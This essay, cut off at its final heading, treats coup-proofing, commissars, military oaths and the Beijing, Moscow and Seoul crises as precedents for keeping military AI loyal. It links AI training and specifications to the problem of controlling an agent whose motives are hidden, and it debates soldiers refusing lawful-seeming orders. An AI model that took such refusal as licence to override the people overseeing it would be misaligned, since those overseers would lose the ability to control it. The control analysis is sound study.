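# Coup-proofing, political commissars and party armies as precedents for loyal military AI

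## Why do rulers fear their own armies?

Rulers need soldiers against enemies at home and abroad, but the same soldiers can turn on them. Coup-proofing is the set of measures a regime takes in response, to make it hard for a small group in its armed forces to seize power. Rulers have raised a second army to watch the first, put party officials beside commanders, filled the units around the palace with relatives and members of their own sect, dismissed or shot officers whose loyalty they doubted, and taught recruits devotion to a leader or a cause.

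A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) takes its account of how a coup works from Edward Luttwak's handbook on staging one. A small group takes control of a critical part of the state machinery, uses it to cut the government off from the rest, and then depends on everyone else quickly accepting the new rulers. In a self-coup, the sitting leader illegally overrides the parliament, the courts or another branch of government. An army that obeys him then helps him break the law, and it can hinder him by refusing.

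### How often coups happen

The answer depends on whether one counts the fall of rulers or of regimes. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules about which group supplies the leaders, so a regime can outlive its ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, succeeded him and the regime continued. Fewer than half of the leadership changes in the autocracies they studied also ended the regime.

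About a third of these regimes ended in a coup and about a quarter in an election, according to *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of the book that the three political scientists later based on the data. Coups had also created 45 per cent of the regimes. A coup can succeed with few resources. Muammar al-Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 with a small number of allies and 48 rounds of ammunition. A ruler who took power in a coup knows that coups can work, and the political scientist Victor Menaldo notes that dictators tend to mistrust the organisations that brought them to power, including the military.

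The army looks even more dangerous when we count leaders instead of regimes. According to figures cited in McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Their share of all changes of leader from 1919 to 2004, including lawful ones, is nearly 9 per cent. Sources also differ on the number of coups. For Syria, Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949, while McMahon and Slantchev count eight or more between 1950 and 1970. The three coups of 1949 explain only part of that gap, and the rest presumably comes from different rules about what to count.

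Coups became a less common way for autocrats to fall after the Cold War. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* links this partly to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent afterwards. Rulers may also have learned how to prevent coups.

### Quinlivan's five methods

Arab states had fifty-five attempted coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Yet the two most coup-prone countries, Syria and Iraq, came under rulers who stayed in power for decades. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970 and ruled until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979 and ruled until a foreign invasion removed him in 2003. Quinlivan, writing while both were still in office, found five methods common to their regimes and Saudi Arabia's: they used family, ethnic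 and religious loyalties to fill the posts that matter in a coup, built an armed force parallel to the regular army, set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another, encouraged technical skill among regular officers, and funded all of this.

The first method is limited by the size of the trusted group. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asad family belongs, were about 12 per cent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been fewer than 14 of them for every 1,000 inhabitants. A serious internal conflict such as Northern Ireland's might require 20. A minority of that size can more or less police a country, but filling an army is much harder. The 10,000 lower-ranking troops of one division would take every man aged 20 to 39 in a community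 of more than 70,000. A regime that wants a large army therefore has to arm people it does not trust, and it uses the other methods to make that risk tolerable.

The parallel force has to be loyal, close to the capital and well enough armed to stop any disloyal units that reach key sites, but it can be weaker than the regular army and unable to defeat it in a civil war. It should also report to the ruler outside the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia's National Guard draws on the tribes that supported the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. Its main garrisons lie between Riyadh and the regular army, which the state has housed in purpose-built cities near the borders. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from a single brigade at the start of the war with Iran in 1980 to twenty-eight. Saddam's home town of Tikrit could not supply enough men for a force of that size, so the Guard recruited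 more widely. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard to protect itself from threats that included the Republican Guard.

The same problem was sharper in Syria, where the danger came from a force created to prevent coups, under the ruler's own brother. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Asad came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. He used other forces of the same kind to contain the threat, bringing in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce his own Republican Guard. For about a month in early 1984, the units faced each other in the capital. The standoff ended when Rifaat accepted his brother's authority at a meeting, and he later went into exile in Geneva.

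Rulers create multiple security agencies for a similar reason. In June 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. Afterwards the regime kept several agencies with overlapping duties, one of them large enough to place agents at every level of the military. When several agencies report separately to one ruler, each has a reason to expose the others.

Quinlivan argues that training officers can protect a ruler who fears them, because it makes them see the risks of a coup. A competent officer who knows that a parallel force guards the capital will want to outnumber it. He therefore needs more units, more fellow plotters and more messages between them, and every message gives the security services a chance to discover the plot. The arrangement depends on money. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had oil revenue to spend on whole groups as well as on guards' pay. Syria, which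 was poorer, handed out import licences and tolerated smuggling by its security officials.

Quinlivan's three cases are at best suggestive evidence that the methods work. He infers success from the regimes' survival and does not compare them with rulers who did the same things and fell. Wider statistical work by Jonathan Powell, which McMahon and Slantchev discuss, did find that coups were rarer where such measures were in place. Quinlivan also says that the methods reduced the regimes' usable fighting power.

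### The guardianship dilemma

All five methods respond to the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Machiavelli made the point about mercenary captains, arguing that a ruler cannot trust able ones and will be ruined by incompetent ones. Political scientists usually call the ruler the principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf a soldier acts. The principal must give the army the means of violence before knowing how it will use them. A few states, such as Costa Rica, have avoided the dilemma by having no army. For other states, the traditional inference is that a greater outside threat requires a stronger army, which raises the risk of a coup.

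Earlier formal models mostly traced the problem to promises that nobody can enforce. In one by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, the ruler cannot credibly promise soldiers enough pay to keep them loyal, and so keeps the army too small. In another, by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, officers overthrow a new democracy because it cannot credibly promise to leave them alone once it no longer needs them for repression. McMahon and Slantchev think both accounts overstate the difficulty of making promises to the military, and they return to the dilemma itself. They point out that plotters who succeed inherit the old ruler's enemies. After Mali's officers toppled their president in March 2012, they still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

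Their model has a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general and gives him resources; the general then stays loyal or attempts a coup; whoever is left in charge of the army has to fight the outside threat. Let *s* be the army's strength (the general's competence times his resources), *T* the size of the threat, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guards. The general's position under the present regime is worth *b*, on a scale where death or prison is 0 and ruling the country is 1, and an attempted coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

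*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ [*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*

The left side is what he gets by serving, which he keeps only if the army defeats the threat. On the right side, he has to defeat first the guards and then the threat.

With the values used in the paper's plots, a larger threat lets the ruler safely build a stronger army. In those plots, *b* is 0.25, *c* is 0.30, and the general is sixteen times as competent as the ruler. Against a threat of size 4, a ruler who weighs safety against expense wants an army of strength 4. The general gains 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. Against a threat of size 1, the ruler wants an army of strength 3, but an army that strong would rebel, so she can safely build one of only about 2.2.

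If the ruler knows the size of the threat, she can always avoid a coup, though sometimes only by leaving the army weaker than defence requires. The risk arises when the general knows more about the threat than she does, which is likely because assessing threats is his job. On this account, coups result more from misjudged threats than from grave ones. If she provides an army of strength 4 and the threat turns out to be 1, a coup is worth 0.34 to the general and loyalty 0.20. If she plays safe with an army of strength 2.2 and the threat turns out to be 4, the army stays loyal, but its chance of winning falls from a half to roughly 35 per cent.

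The model fits some of the evidence. Two statistical studies that McMahon and Slantchev cited found coups less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis, which is when ruler and general should find it easiest to agree about the danger. But those findings have other possible explanations (an army at the front has fewer chances to plot), and disagreement between a ruler and her generals is very hard to measure. The model also implies that a ruler should always hire the ablest general available and control him through resources, whereas a rival theory holds that dictators prefer mediocrities. For evidence on this, McMahon and Slantchev looked at the 27 men, besides Saddam himself, who held Iraq's top commands in 1987 and 1988. Nineteen kept their posts or won promotion in the first years after the war with Iran. This is some evidence against the idea that Saddam discarded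 able commanders once he no longer needed them, but it covers only one country, one rank and a short period. The model also ends once the army has met the threat, whereas a real ruler then has to live beside a strong army that no longer has an enemy.

Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) replies that a coup is only one way for an army to betray a ruler. Soldiers can also stand aside while a rebellion or a crowd brings him down, or accept the regime that follows. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general has neither option and gets nothing if the outside threat wins. If he could instead expect something after defeat, such as a pension and his rank under the new government, a stronger threat would not necessarily make him more loyal, and he might decide that fighting is pointless.

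This also bears on Quinlivan's claim that the military's active opposition threatens a regime but its passivity does not. Tunisia in 2011 is hard to reconcile with that claim. President Ben Ali fled after weeks of protest and, as Geddes and colleagues describe it, military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated in a move towards democracy. An army that is safe from plotters may still not fight for its ruler, and much seems to depend on how officers expect the other side to treat them. During the Iraqi uprisings of 1991, rebels attacked security men who had surrendered and the families of officials. Quinlivan suggests that this may have hardened support for Saddam among people who could not hope to be spared. By the same reasoning, he advised any coalition that wanted to bring Saddam down that an offer of survival would erode support for the regime faster than a threat of destruction.

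People worry about armies because armies control the tools of large-scale violence. Brooks, in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, warns that this concern can obscure the risks from newer, technological means of coercion. Military AI may be one such means. It includes any AI system used by armed forces, from models that analyse intelligence and draft plans to autonomous weapons. Many current systems are built around a large model whose behaviour is shaped in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it general knowledge and skill but no settled role. The developer then trains it on examples of the answers the developer wants and rewards outputs that people or automated graders score highly. Many developers also write a model specification, which states how the model should behave and whose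 instructions take priority, and some train the model on that document directly. Finally, whoever deploys the model gives it instructions, such as a standing description of its task and then particular orders. None of these stages produces a readable list of the model's motives. People compare such systems with soldiers because both hold force on behalf of a principal who cannot see their motives.

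## To whom or what is an army loyal?

Real officers can owe loyalty to several things at once, unlike the general in McMahon and Slantchev's model, who has one ruler to serve or betray. The object of loyalty is usually a person, a party, the state or a constitution. An army loyal to a person follows the leader even against the leader's own party. An army loyal to a party defends that party's rule, whoever leads it, even against a parliament or an electorate. An army loyal to the state obeys whoever holds office, so that the country keeps working when governments change. An army loyal to a constitution obeys office-holders only while they keep to the rules that gave them office.

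Most orders, such as guarding a border, satisfy all four loyalties. The loyalties conflict when a leader breaks with the party, a ruling party loses an election, or an elected president sends troops into parliament. An officer can therefore serve for thirty years without anyone, including the officer, learning which loyalty comes first.

### What soldiers swear

Military oaths are an attempt to settle the question in advance, and their wording varies a good deal.

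| Oath | What the soldier swears to serve or defend | Whom the soldier promises to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | The constitution, the Reich and its lawful institutions | The president and superiors |
| Germany, December 1933 | People and fatherland | Nobody named |
| Germany, August 1934 | Nothing besides Hitler | Adolf Hitler, unconditionally |
| Soviet Union, final decades | The people, the Soviet homeland and the Soviet government | Commanders and superiors |
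| China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) | The people and the motherland | The Communist Party's leadership, and orders |
| United States, enlisted | The Constitution | The president and officers, under regulations and military law |
| United States, officers | The Constitution | Nobody |

German soldiers' sworn loyalty shifted from the constitution to Hitler in two steps. In December 1933, the Nazi government replaced the constitution in the oath with the people and fatherland. On 2 August 1934, the day President Paul von Hindenburg died, soldiers swore a new oath to Hitler by name. It gave his titles as leader of the Reich and supreme commander of the armed forces, but it bound soldiers to him personally, with no exception for unlawful orders and no provision for a successor. After the war, many generals said this oath had kept them from resisting. That explanation was convenient for them,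 and officers who had sworn the same oath tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

The American oaths for officers and enlisted personnel both begin with the Constitution, but only enlisted personnel promise to obey the president and their officers. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* presents this as a deliberate division of labour, in which officers check that orders are lawful before passing them down. The difference gives officers less freedom to disobey than it might seem to. Jason Smith of the National War College points out in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination* (2025) that American military law presumes that orders from civilian authorities are lawful and punishes those who disobey them.

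A soldier's oath is a poor guide to who controls the army. Members of China's People's Liberation Army first promise to follow the Chinese Communist Party's leadership, but Soviet soldiers made no pledge to their Communist Party, although it controlled the army for seventy years.

### Professional and partisan control

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gives the standard account of how civilians can secure an army's obedience. Under what Huntington called objective control, civilians make the army professional. Officers get authority over military matters, and in return they stay out of politics and serve whichever government lawfully holds power. Under subjective control, one civilian group makes the army partisan by bringing in its own members and instilling its own interests and beliefs. Huntington preferred objective control because, he argued, civilians never form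 a single bloc, so an army that shares the outlook of "the civilians" in practice belongs to one faction.

In Huntington's scheme, an army loyal to a person or a party is under subjective control, while a professional army serves the state. The scheme assumes that officers can tell who holds legitimate authority, so it helps less when the lawful government attacks the constitution. Professional officers may also come to see themselves as servants of the nation and then decide that the current government is harming it, as Samuel Finer argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962).

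China's leaders reject the professional model. They call an army that answers to the state instead of the party "nationalised". Torigian (2026) reports in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that a reform-minded history journal once promised the leadership it would avoid eight sensitive subjects, the first of which was nationalising the army.

### Beijing, May 1989

The best-known Chinese officer to hesitate over such a conflict was Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army. On 18 May 1989, as protesters filled central Beijing, his superiors summoned him from the hospital, where he was being treated for kidney stones, and ordered him to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by 20 May to enforce martial law. He declined to lead them. A six-hour recording of his closed trial appeared online in late 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top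 Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990.

Xu explained his reasons in court, according to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). He had told his superiors that a mass political movement called for political methods, that the police should be enough if force was necessary, and that field troops could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that in Beijing, unlike in a war, good people and bad were mixed together, and that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". He still telephoned the order to his unit's political commissar, the party's officer alongside the commander. He told the judge that the unit should carry it out but that he personally was unwilling to take part.

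Prosecutors wanted to show that Xu had challenged the party. Witnesses testified that he had called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the party's name and said it should come from the state. Xu denied this and said he had suggested that the party's Politburo, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, discuss the decision together. He said he had added that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could discuss it too, because the constitution had made the armed forces part of the state. Torigian thinks Xu did mention the Congress but doubts that a general with his career would have denied the party's right to command. Xu had good reason to play down his words, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate them because party leaders had feared in 1989 that the Congress might escape their control.

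Xu's defiance was also less complete than his later fame suggests. The next day fellow officers persuaded him to comply, and he began giving instructions for the move. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the previous night to strip him of his command. The 38th set out without him, and crowds kept it from the city centre on 20 May. Xu received five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*. He argued in his defence that the soldiers served the party and would enforce martial law whether he led them or not. He was right, which is one reason a party army can survive a senior general's refusal.

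His case also shows how hard it was to separate loyalty to the party from loyalty to one person. Deng Xiaoping decided on martial law at a meeting in his own home. Most members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, thought this was a terrible idea. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, refused to enforce martial law but accepted that the decision was Deng's to make. Torigian explains that this generation saw Deng as the party's core, so rejecting him meant rejecting the party.

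### Moscow, August 1991

Two years later, Soviet officers faced rival leaders who claimed to speak for the state. On 18 August 1991 a group that included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, and the next day it declared a state of emergency. Tanks entered Moscow. From the Russian parliament building, Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic that June, denounced the group's orders as unlawful, and crowds gathered to protect the building.

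During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, a few tank crews went over to Yeltsin. Senior airborne officers kept in touch with both sides, and members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building. Three civilians died in the streets on the night of 20 August, and the defence minister pulled the troops out the next day. It is hard to tell which officers acted on principle and which out of caution, because those who waited to see who would win behaved much like those who thought the orders illegal. Many also remembered Tbilisi in 1989 and Vilnius in January 1991, where soldiers had killed civilians and politicians had then let the army take the blame.

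Xi Jinping, China's leader, holds that the Soviet Union fell partly because the Communist Party had lost control of the army to the state. But an officer loyal to the party would not have known what to do during the August 1991 coup, because the plotters were senior Communists and the man they had detained, Mikhail Gorbachev, was the party's general secretary.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's martial law crisis tested an army that was supposed to serve a constitution. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the opposition-controlled National Assembly and the election commission, in what judges later called a self-coup. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police, and all 190 present voted to demand an end to martial law. Within hours, the troops withdrew and Yoon's cabinet lifted the decree.

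Some soldiers held back. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out, and that he had told reinforcements to stop short of a bridge leading to the Assembly. Some special forces soldiers bowed in apology as they left. Others kept going. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, Park Ung (2026) interviewed a guard who had held on to two soldiers as they pushed past the Assembly's staff.

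The generals did much more to carry out the plan. On 21 September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years for their part in an insurrection. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the judges held they had abandoned the military's political neutrality. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, received the longest term. *Martial Law Command All Sentenced to Prison* (Choi Ki-chul, 2026) describes a memo in which Yeo had planned the arrest of fourteen prominent people. Yoon told Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one, and Lee passed the order down. Yet the generals who obeyed often restrained their troops as well. Lee had told his men to go unarmed, and Park An-su, the martial law commander, had forbidden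 the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.

Judges have disagreed about why the night ended without bloodshed. The court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 counted his efforts to limit the use of force in his favour (Han Soo-hyun, 2026, *Yoon, 'Insurrection Leader', Gets Life at First Trial*). The judges in the commanders' case attributed the lack of violence at the Assembly to the citizens who resisted and to the field commanders and soldiers who carried out their task passively. Even on the second account, it is unclear how far the army chose the constitution over the president, because the troops withdrew only after the Assembly had voted, when obeying the law had become much simpler.

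Not all of these findings are final. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, after finding that his decree lacked legal grounds and violated required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for related offences, including denying cabinet members their right to deliberate (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon has appealed against his life sentence for leading the insurrection, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. The commanders' convictions come from a court of first instance.

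Prosecutors have also had setbacks. In October 2026 a court acquitted two former generals of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). In November the Supreme Court sent back the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo, requiring strict proof that he had intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. Officers who say they merely followed orders may benefit if judges apply the same standard to them.

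An order can reveal little about its purpose, as a related case shows. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the court's finding that the flights were meant to provoke the North and so create a pretext for martial law. The soldiers who launched the drones could easily have seen the mission as ordinary defence.

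### Should soldiers judge the constitution?

Graham Parsons, a philosopher who resigned from the US military academy at West Point in 2025, thinks that soldiers must sometimes refuse orders that are not plainly illegal. His main example in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (2025) is the declaration of martial law in Seoul. South Korean law allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances, and no ordinary soldier could have known that night that the declaration was defective. If soldiers must obey every order that is not plainly illegal, they were obliged to fight their way into the Assembly, which Parsons finds absurd. He argues that an army that attacks the legislature for the president has taken a side, so political neutrality requires it to refuse.

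Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute had already objected to an earlier version of his argument. Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, writes that almost nobody in the American military is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy. She argues that soldiers who believe they know better than elected leaders what society needs will end up deciding who governs. In her view, courts and legislatures should make dangerous orders unlawful, and until they do, an officer can obey or resign. Smith adds the practical question of what an officer should do if the Supreme Court upholds an order the officer has already refused as unconstitutional.

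An army that intervenes even once to save the constitution shows everyone that it decides when the constitution needs saving. The critics' main cautionary example is Turkey, whose army claimed a special duty to defend secular democracy and used it to justify repeated coups. Officers in Egypt in 2013 and in Thailand in 2006 and 2014 also presented their takeovers as rescues.

Parsons replies that he defends only passive refusal, meaning that a soldier who disobeys should accept punishment and do nothing to obstruct the civilian authorities. This separates his proposal from the Turkish, Egyptian and Thai cases, in which armies seized power, but passive refusal can still do harm. A ruler can fall when the army merely stands aside, as happened in Tunisia in 2011, and generals who know this can bargain by threatening to stand aside.

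The events in Seoul are also a problem for the critics' position. Schake wants the military to be inert when the constitution is under assault, but troops ordered to clear a parliament cannot be both inert and obedient. She also leaves the rescue to the legislature. South Korea's legislature was able to rescue itself because the soldiers had failed to stop the vote, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule.

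The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Smith accepts that an order to launch a coup or shoot peaceful protesters would be illegal and that soldiers should refuse it. The remaining dispute is over orders that look lawful and that nobody can check in time. For these, Smith's later article, *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity* (2025), recommends "structured dissent", in which the officer consults lawyers, asks for the order in writing, raises the matter with superiors and seeks a court ruling. Soldiers sent to the US Capitol might meanwhile secure the building so that legislators can still meet. Smith distinguishes this from resistance, which he takes to include deliberate delay. But if the order was to stop the legislators from meeting, an officer who follows his advice is disobeying it while the lawyers review it.

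Structured dissent also depends on superiors who tolerate questions. Party rules from 1980 allowed Xu to state his disagreement, and even excused members from carrying out a decision in extremely urgent cases where doing so would immediately cause serious harm. Yet when Xu said that a written order would be better, the remark became part of the case against him, even though he explained that he had a poor memory and wanted a record in case anything went wrong.

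Legislators could write the exception into law beforehand. Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* proposes a limited "safe harbour" statute for senior American officers who defy a president's order to use force at home in ways that threaten civil rights. *Military Reviews Procedure for Refusing Orders* (Kim Hyo-jung, 2026) reports that South Korea's defence ministry was considering something broader in June 2026. Soldiers would first object to a suspect order, someone would assess its legality, and the soldiers could then refuse it in certain cases. The assessment would have to be quick. On the night of Yoon's decree, about two and a half hours passed between his announcement and the lawmakers' vote.

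## How does a party control an army through commissars?

To control an army, a ruling party has to know what the officers are doing and be able to stop them. Communist parties have usually done this through political commissars, officers the party appoints to share or supervise command and to report on a unit's loyalty. The Bolsheviks developed the system in Russia after 1917. China's Communist Party adapted it and still uses it, and the Soviet Union spread it to allied dictatorships during the Cold War.

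### The commander, the commissar and the secret policeman

The Bolsheviks took power with very few armed supporters. The political scientist Adam Casey explains in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024) that they distrusted standing armies and feared that a general would take over their revolution, as Napoleon had done in France. But they faced a civil war, and hardly any party members knew how to run a division. Leon Trotsky, who built the Red Army, therefore recruited former officers of the tsar's army, many of whom had lost a great deal in the revolution.

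From 1918 the party put a commissar beside each of these officers. Under this system of dual command, an order was valid only if the commissar had countersigned it. Trotsky's rules kept the commissar out of tactics. By signing, he vouched that the order had no counter-revolutionary purpose. If he merely thought it foolish, he was supposed to sign it and report his doubts to a higher military council.

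Commissars also reported outside the military chain of command, through political departments that led to the party's Central Committee. This gave the leadership a second account of each unit from someone who did not depend on the unit's commander for promotion.

A secret police officer worked beside the commander and the commissar. He belonged to the Special Department, which the police ran inside the army, nominally for counterintelligence. Soviet leaders assumed that domestic opponents worked for foreign enemies, so in practice the department's officers looked for disloyalty among Soviet soldiers. Casey thinks the secret police officer mattered at least as much as the commissar. The Bolsheviks were the first to have all of these posts at every level of the army, under a single party that was also recruiting officers as members, though Casey points out that they did not invent any of the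 posts. A commander who wanted to plot had to win over or deceive two people who reported to different offices, much as the overlapping security agencies Quinlivan describes each had a reason to expose the others.

### Four reversals in five years

During the 1920s the party trained its own officers, and many commanders who were party members took sole charge of their units. Between 1937 and 1942 the leadership changed its mind four times about whether commanders should have sole charge.

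On 15 August 1937 the government restored commissars by statute. By then the ex-tsarist officers were a small minority and many commanders were communists, so the original reason for dual command had largely gone. But Stalin had turned on his officer corps that summer, and the leadership now distrusted commanders the party itself had trained.

The second change followed a costly war against Finland, whose far smaller army had held off Soviet troops for months. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued decrees for the Soviet legislature, abolished the 1937 statute in *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) and made the commander the "absolute director of troops". The commissar became a deputy commander for political affairs. The Presidium did not mention Finland and said commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks. It moved some supervision higher up by telling the military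 councils of armies and districts to monitor political work daily.

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and commissars returned less than four weeks later. Under the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), a commissar carried full responsibility for a unit's military tasks "equally with the commander". The official explanation was that war had made commanders' work harder and they needed help. But the same order also required commissars to exercise "rigid control" over how units carried out the high command's orders. With whole armies surrounded or in retreat, the leadership probably wanted someone at each headquarters who would stop a commander from withdrawing or surrendering without permission.

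The last change came on 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. In *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet traced the commissar system to "a certain distrust" of the old officers and said that commanders had since proved their devotion in battle. It added that keeping commissars could now become "a drag" on running the army and put the commissars themselves in a false position. Commanders took responsibility for everything in their units, including political work. Many former commissars became political deputies, with the same ranks as other officers, and the army gave the most capable their own commands.

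The first two changes suggest that the party divided command when it feared treason and reunited it when it feared defeat. The later two are harder to explain this way, because the danger of defeat was grave in both July 1941 and October 1942. One difference is that by October 1942 the leadership had watched its commanders fight for fifteen months and had better grounds for trusting them. The decrees are also poor evidence of what the leaders thought. The August 1940 decree said the commissars had fulfilled their tasks, but the party reinstated them eleven months later.

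Still, the reversals give some idea of the harm divided command did. Two people had to agree before a unit could act, and afterwards it was hard to tell which of them was to blame. The army also used experienced men as supervisors when it was short of commanders. It is impossible to say how many battles this lost, because the same years brought a purge, a rapid expansion of the army and an invasion. But the party seems to have decided that the veto did the most harm. After 1942 it gave up the countersignature but kept the political deputies, their separate reporting line and the secret police, so it still received reports on commanders without holding up their orders.

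### Watchers or partners?

Western scholars later disagreed about what the political officers did. In one view, they monitored a hostile institution for the party. Kolkowicz (1966), in *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party*, described the army and the party as institutions in conflict, since officers wanted to run their own profession and the party wanted to control them. He thought the officers were gaining power relative to the party because they had become experts in complex weapons and were much harder to replace than the commanders of Stalin's time. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) similarly describes commanders who had to accept criticism from party officials, political assistants and even their own subordinates, and who were never quite sure of their standing. Party leaders knew that this hurt morale and efficiency but accepted the loss to keep control.

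Colton (1979) disagreed with this whole account, arguing that the party's organs in the army lacked most features of an effective means of control and that political officers had become the commanders' partners. The two lived with the same units and wanted the same things for them. In his view, the army stayed out of power mainly because the party gave officers what they wanted, including money, status and autonomy in professional matters. A study by the CIA (1980) came close to this position, stressing how commanders and political officers depended on each other and avoided conflict.

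Both sides can cite Nikita Khrushchev's dismissal of his defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, in October 1957. Khrushchev accused Zhukov of cutting back the party's work in the army, which suggests a real struggle over control. But the political officers under Zhukov had not been able to stop him, and the party leadership did so while he was abroad.

Colton's reading also follows from how the party defined the job. The 1941 order made commissars answer for their unit's results as well as its loyalty. An official who shares the blame for a unit's failures has a reason to hide them, which makes him a less independent witness. The secret police had less of this problem, since nobody judged them by how well the regiment fought. If Colton is right about the commissars, the police may have done more of the watching. However, the lack of coups does not show which of the two deterred plotters,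 or whether there were many to deter.

### How the Chinese party built its army

In the autumn of 1927, after a failed uprising, Mao Zedong led fewer than a thousand survivors into the hills of Jiangxi. At the village of Sanwan, he reorganised them and put a party branch in every company. Communists in the Nationalist army had usually had one branch for a whole regiment, which gave them too little contact with ordinary soldiers to keep them loyal when their officers changed sides. Mao wrote the following year that the company branches were an important reason his force had not fallen apart. The Soviet party had added commissars to an army whose officers it distrusted, whereas the Chinese party built its army around its own members almost from the start.

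Some officers at first opposed Mao over who should lead the army. They thought its job was to fight and that party committees should leave them alone. A conference at Gutian, in Fujian province, rejected this view in December 1929. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) dates the party's absolute leadership over the army to that meeting. *Politics and the PLA* (Blasko, 2012) traces the best-known statement of the principle to Mao's "Problems of War and Strategy" of 6 November 1938, where Mao wrote that the party commands the gun and that "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party".

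According to Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, a party committee today leads every unit of the PLA from the regiment upwards. A standing committee of five or six people decides all major issues, from military plans to supplies. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary, and the two hold equal rank in the unit. Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out the military part and the commissar the political part, which includes party discipline and political education. In an emergency the commander may act alone and report to the committee afterwards. The commissar does not formally assess the commander, but does give the commander's superior an opinion on the commander's performance. Battalions and companies have more junior political officers.

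The careers of commissars and commanders overlap a good deal. Many political officers began in command posts. When China fought Vietnam over Johnson South Reef in March 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took the captain's place and directed the fighting. A study that Lim cites found five air force commissars who had earlier held senior commands and three who went on to command the air force. The overlap makes commissars more useful in war, but it should also bring their interests closer to those of commanders, as Colton said had happened in the Soviet Union.

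Critics of the system complain, much as the Presidium did in 1942, that decisions take longer, that the rules do not make clear who prevails when two equals disagree, and that commanders who fear a bad report avoid risks. Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent and that Western commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and diplomatic advisers. The comparison with lawyers is weak because a lawyer checks an order against rules that also bind the government, while a commissar checks it against the wishes of one party.

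Some worry that the delay will matter more as armies adopt AI. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, expects AI systems to require fast, decentralised decisions and thinks commissars' equal authority may get in the way (Washington Times, 2025). This is a forecast based on Chinese military writings. The effect would depend largely on how freely commanders use the emergency exception, and the definition of an emergency is vague.

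### Why Beijing rejects a national army

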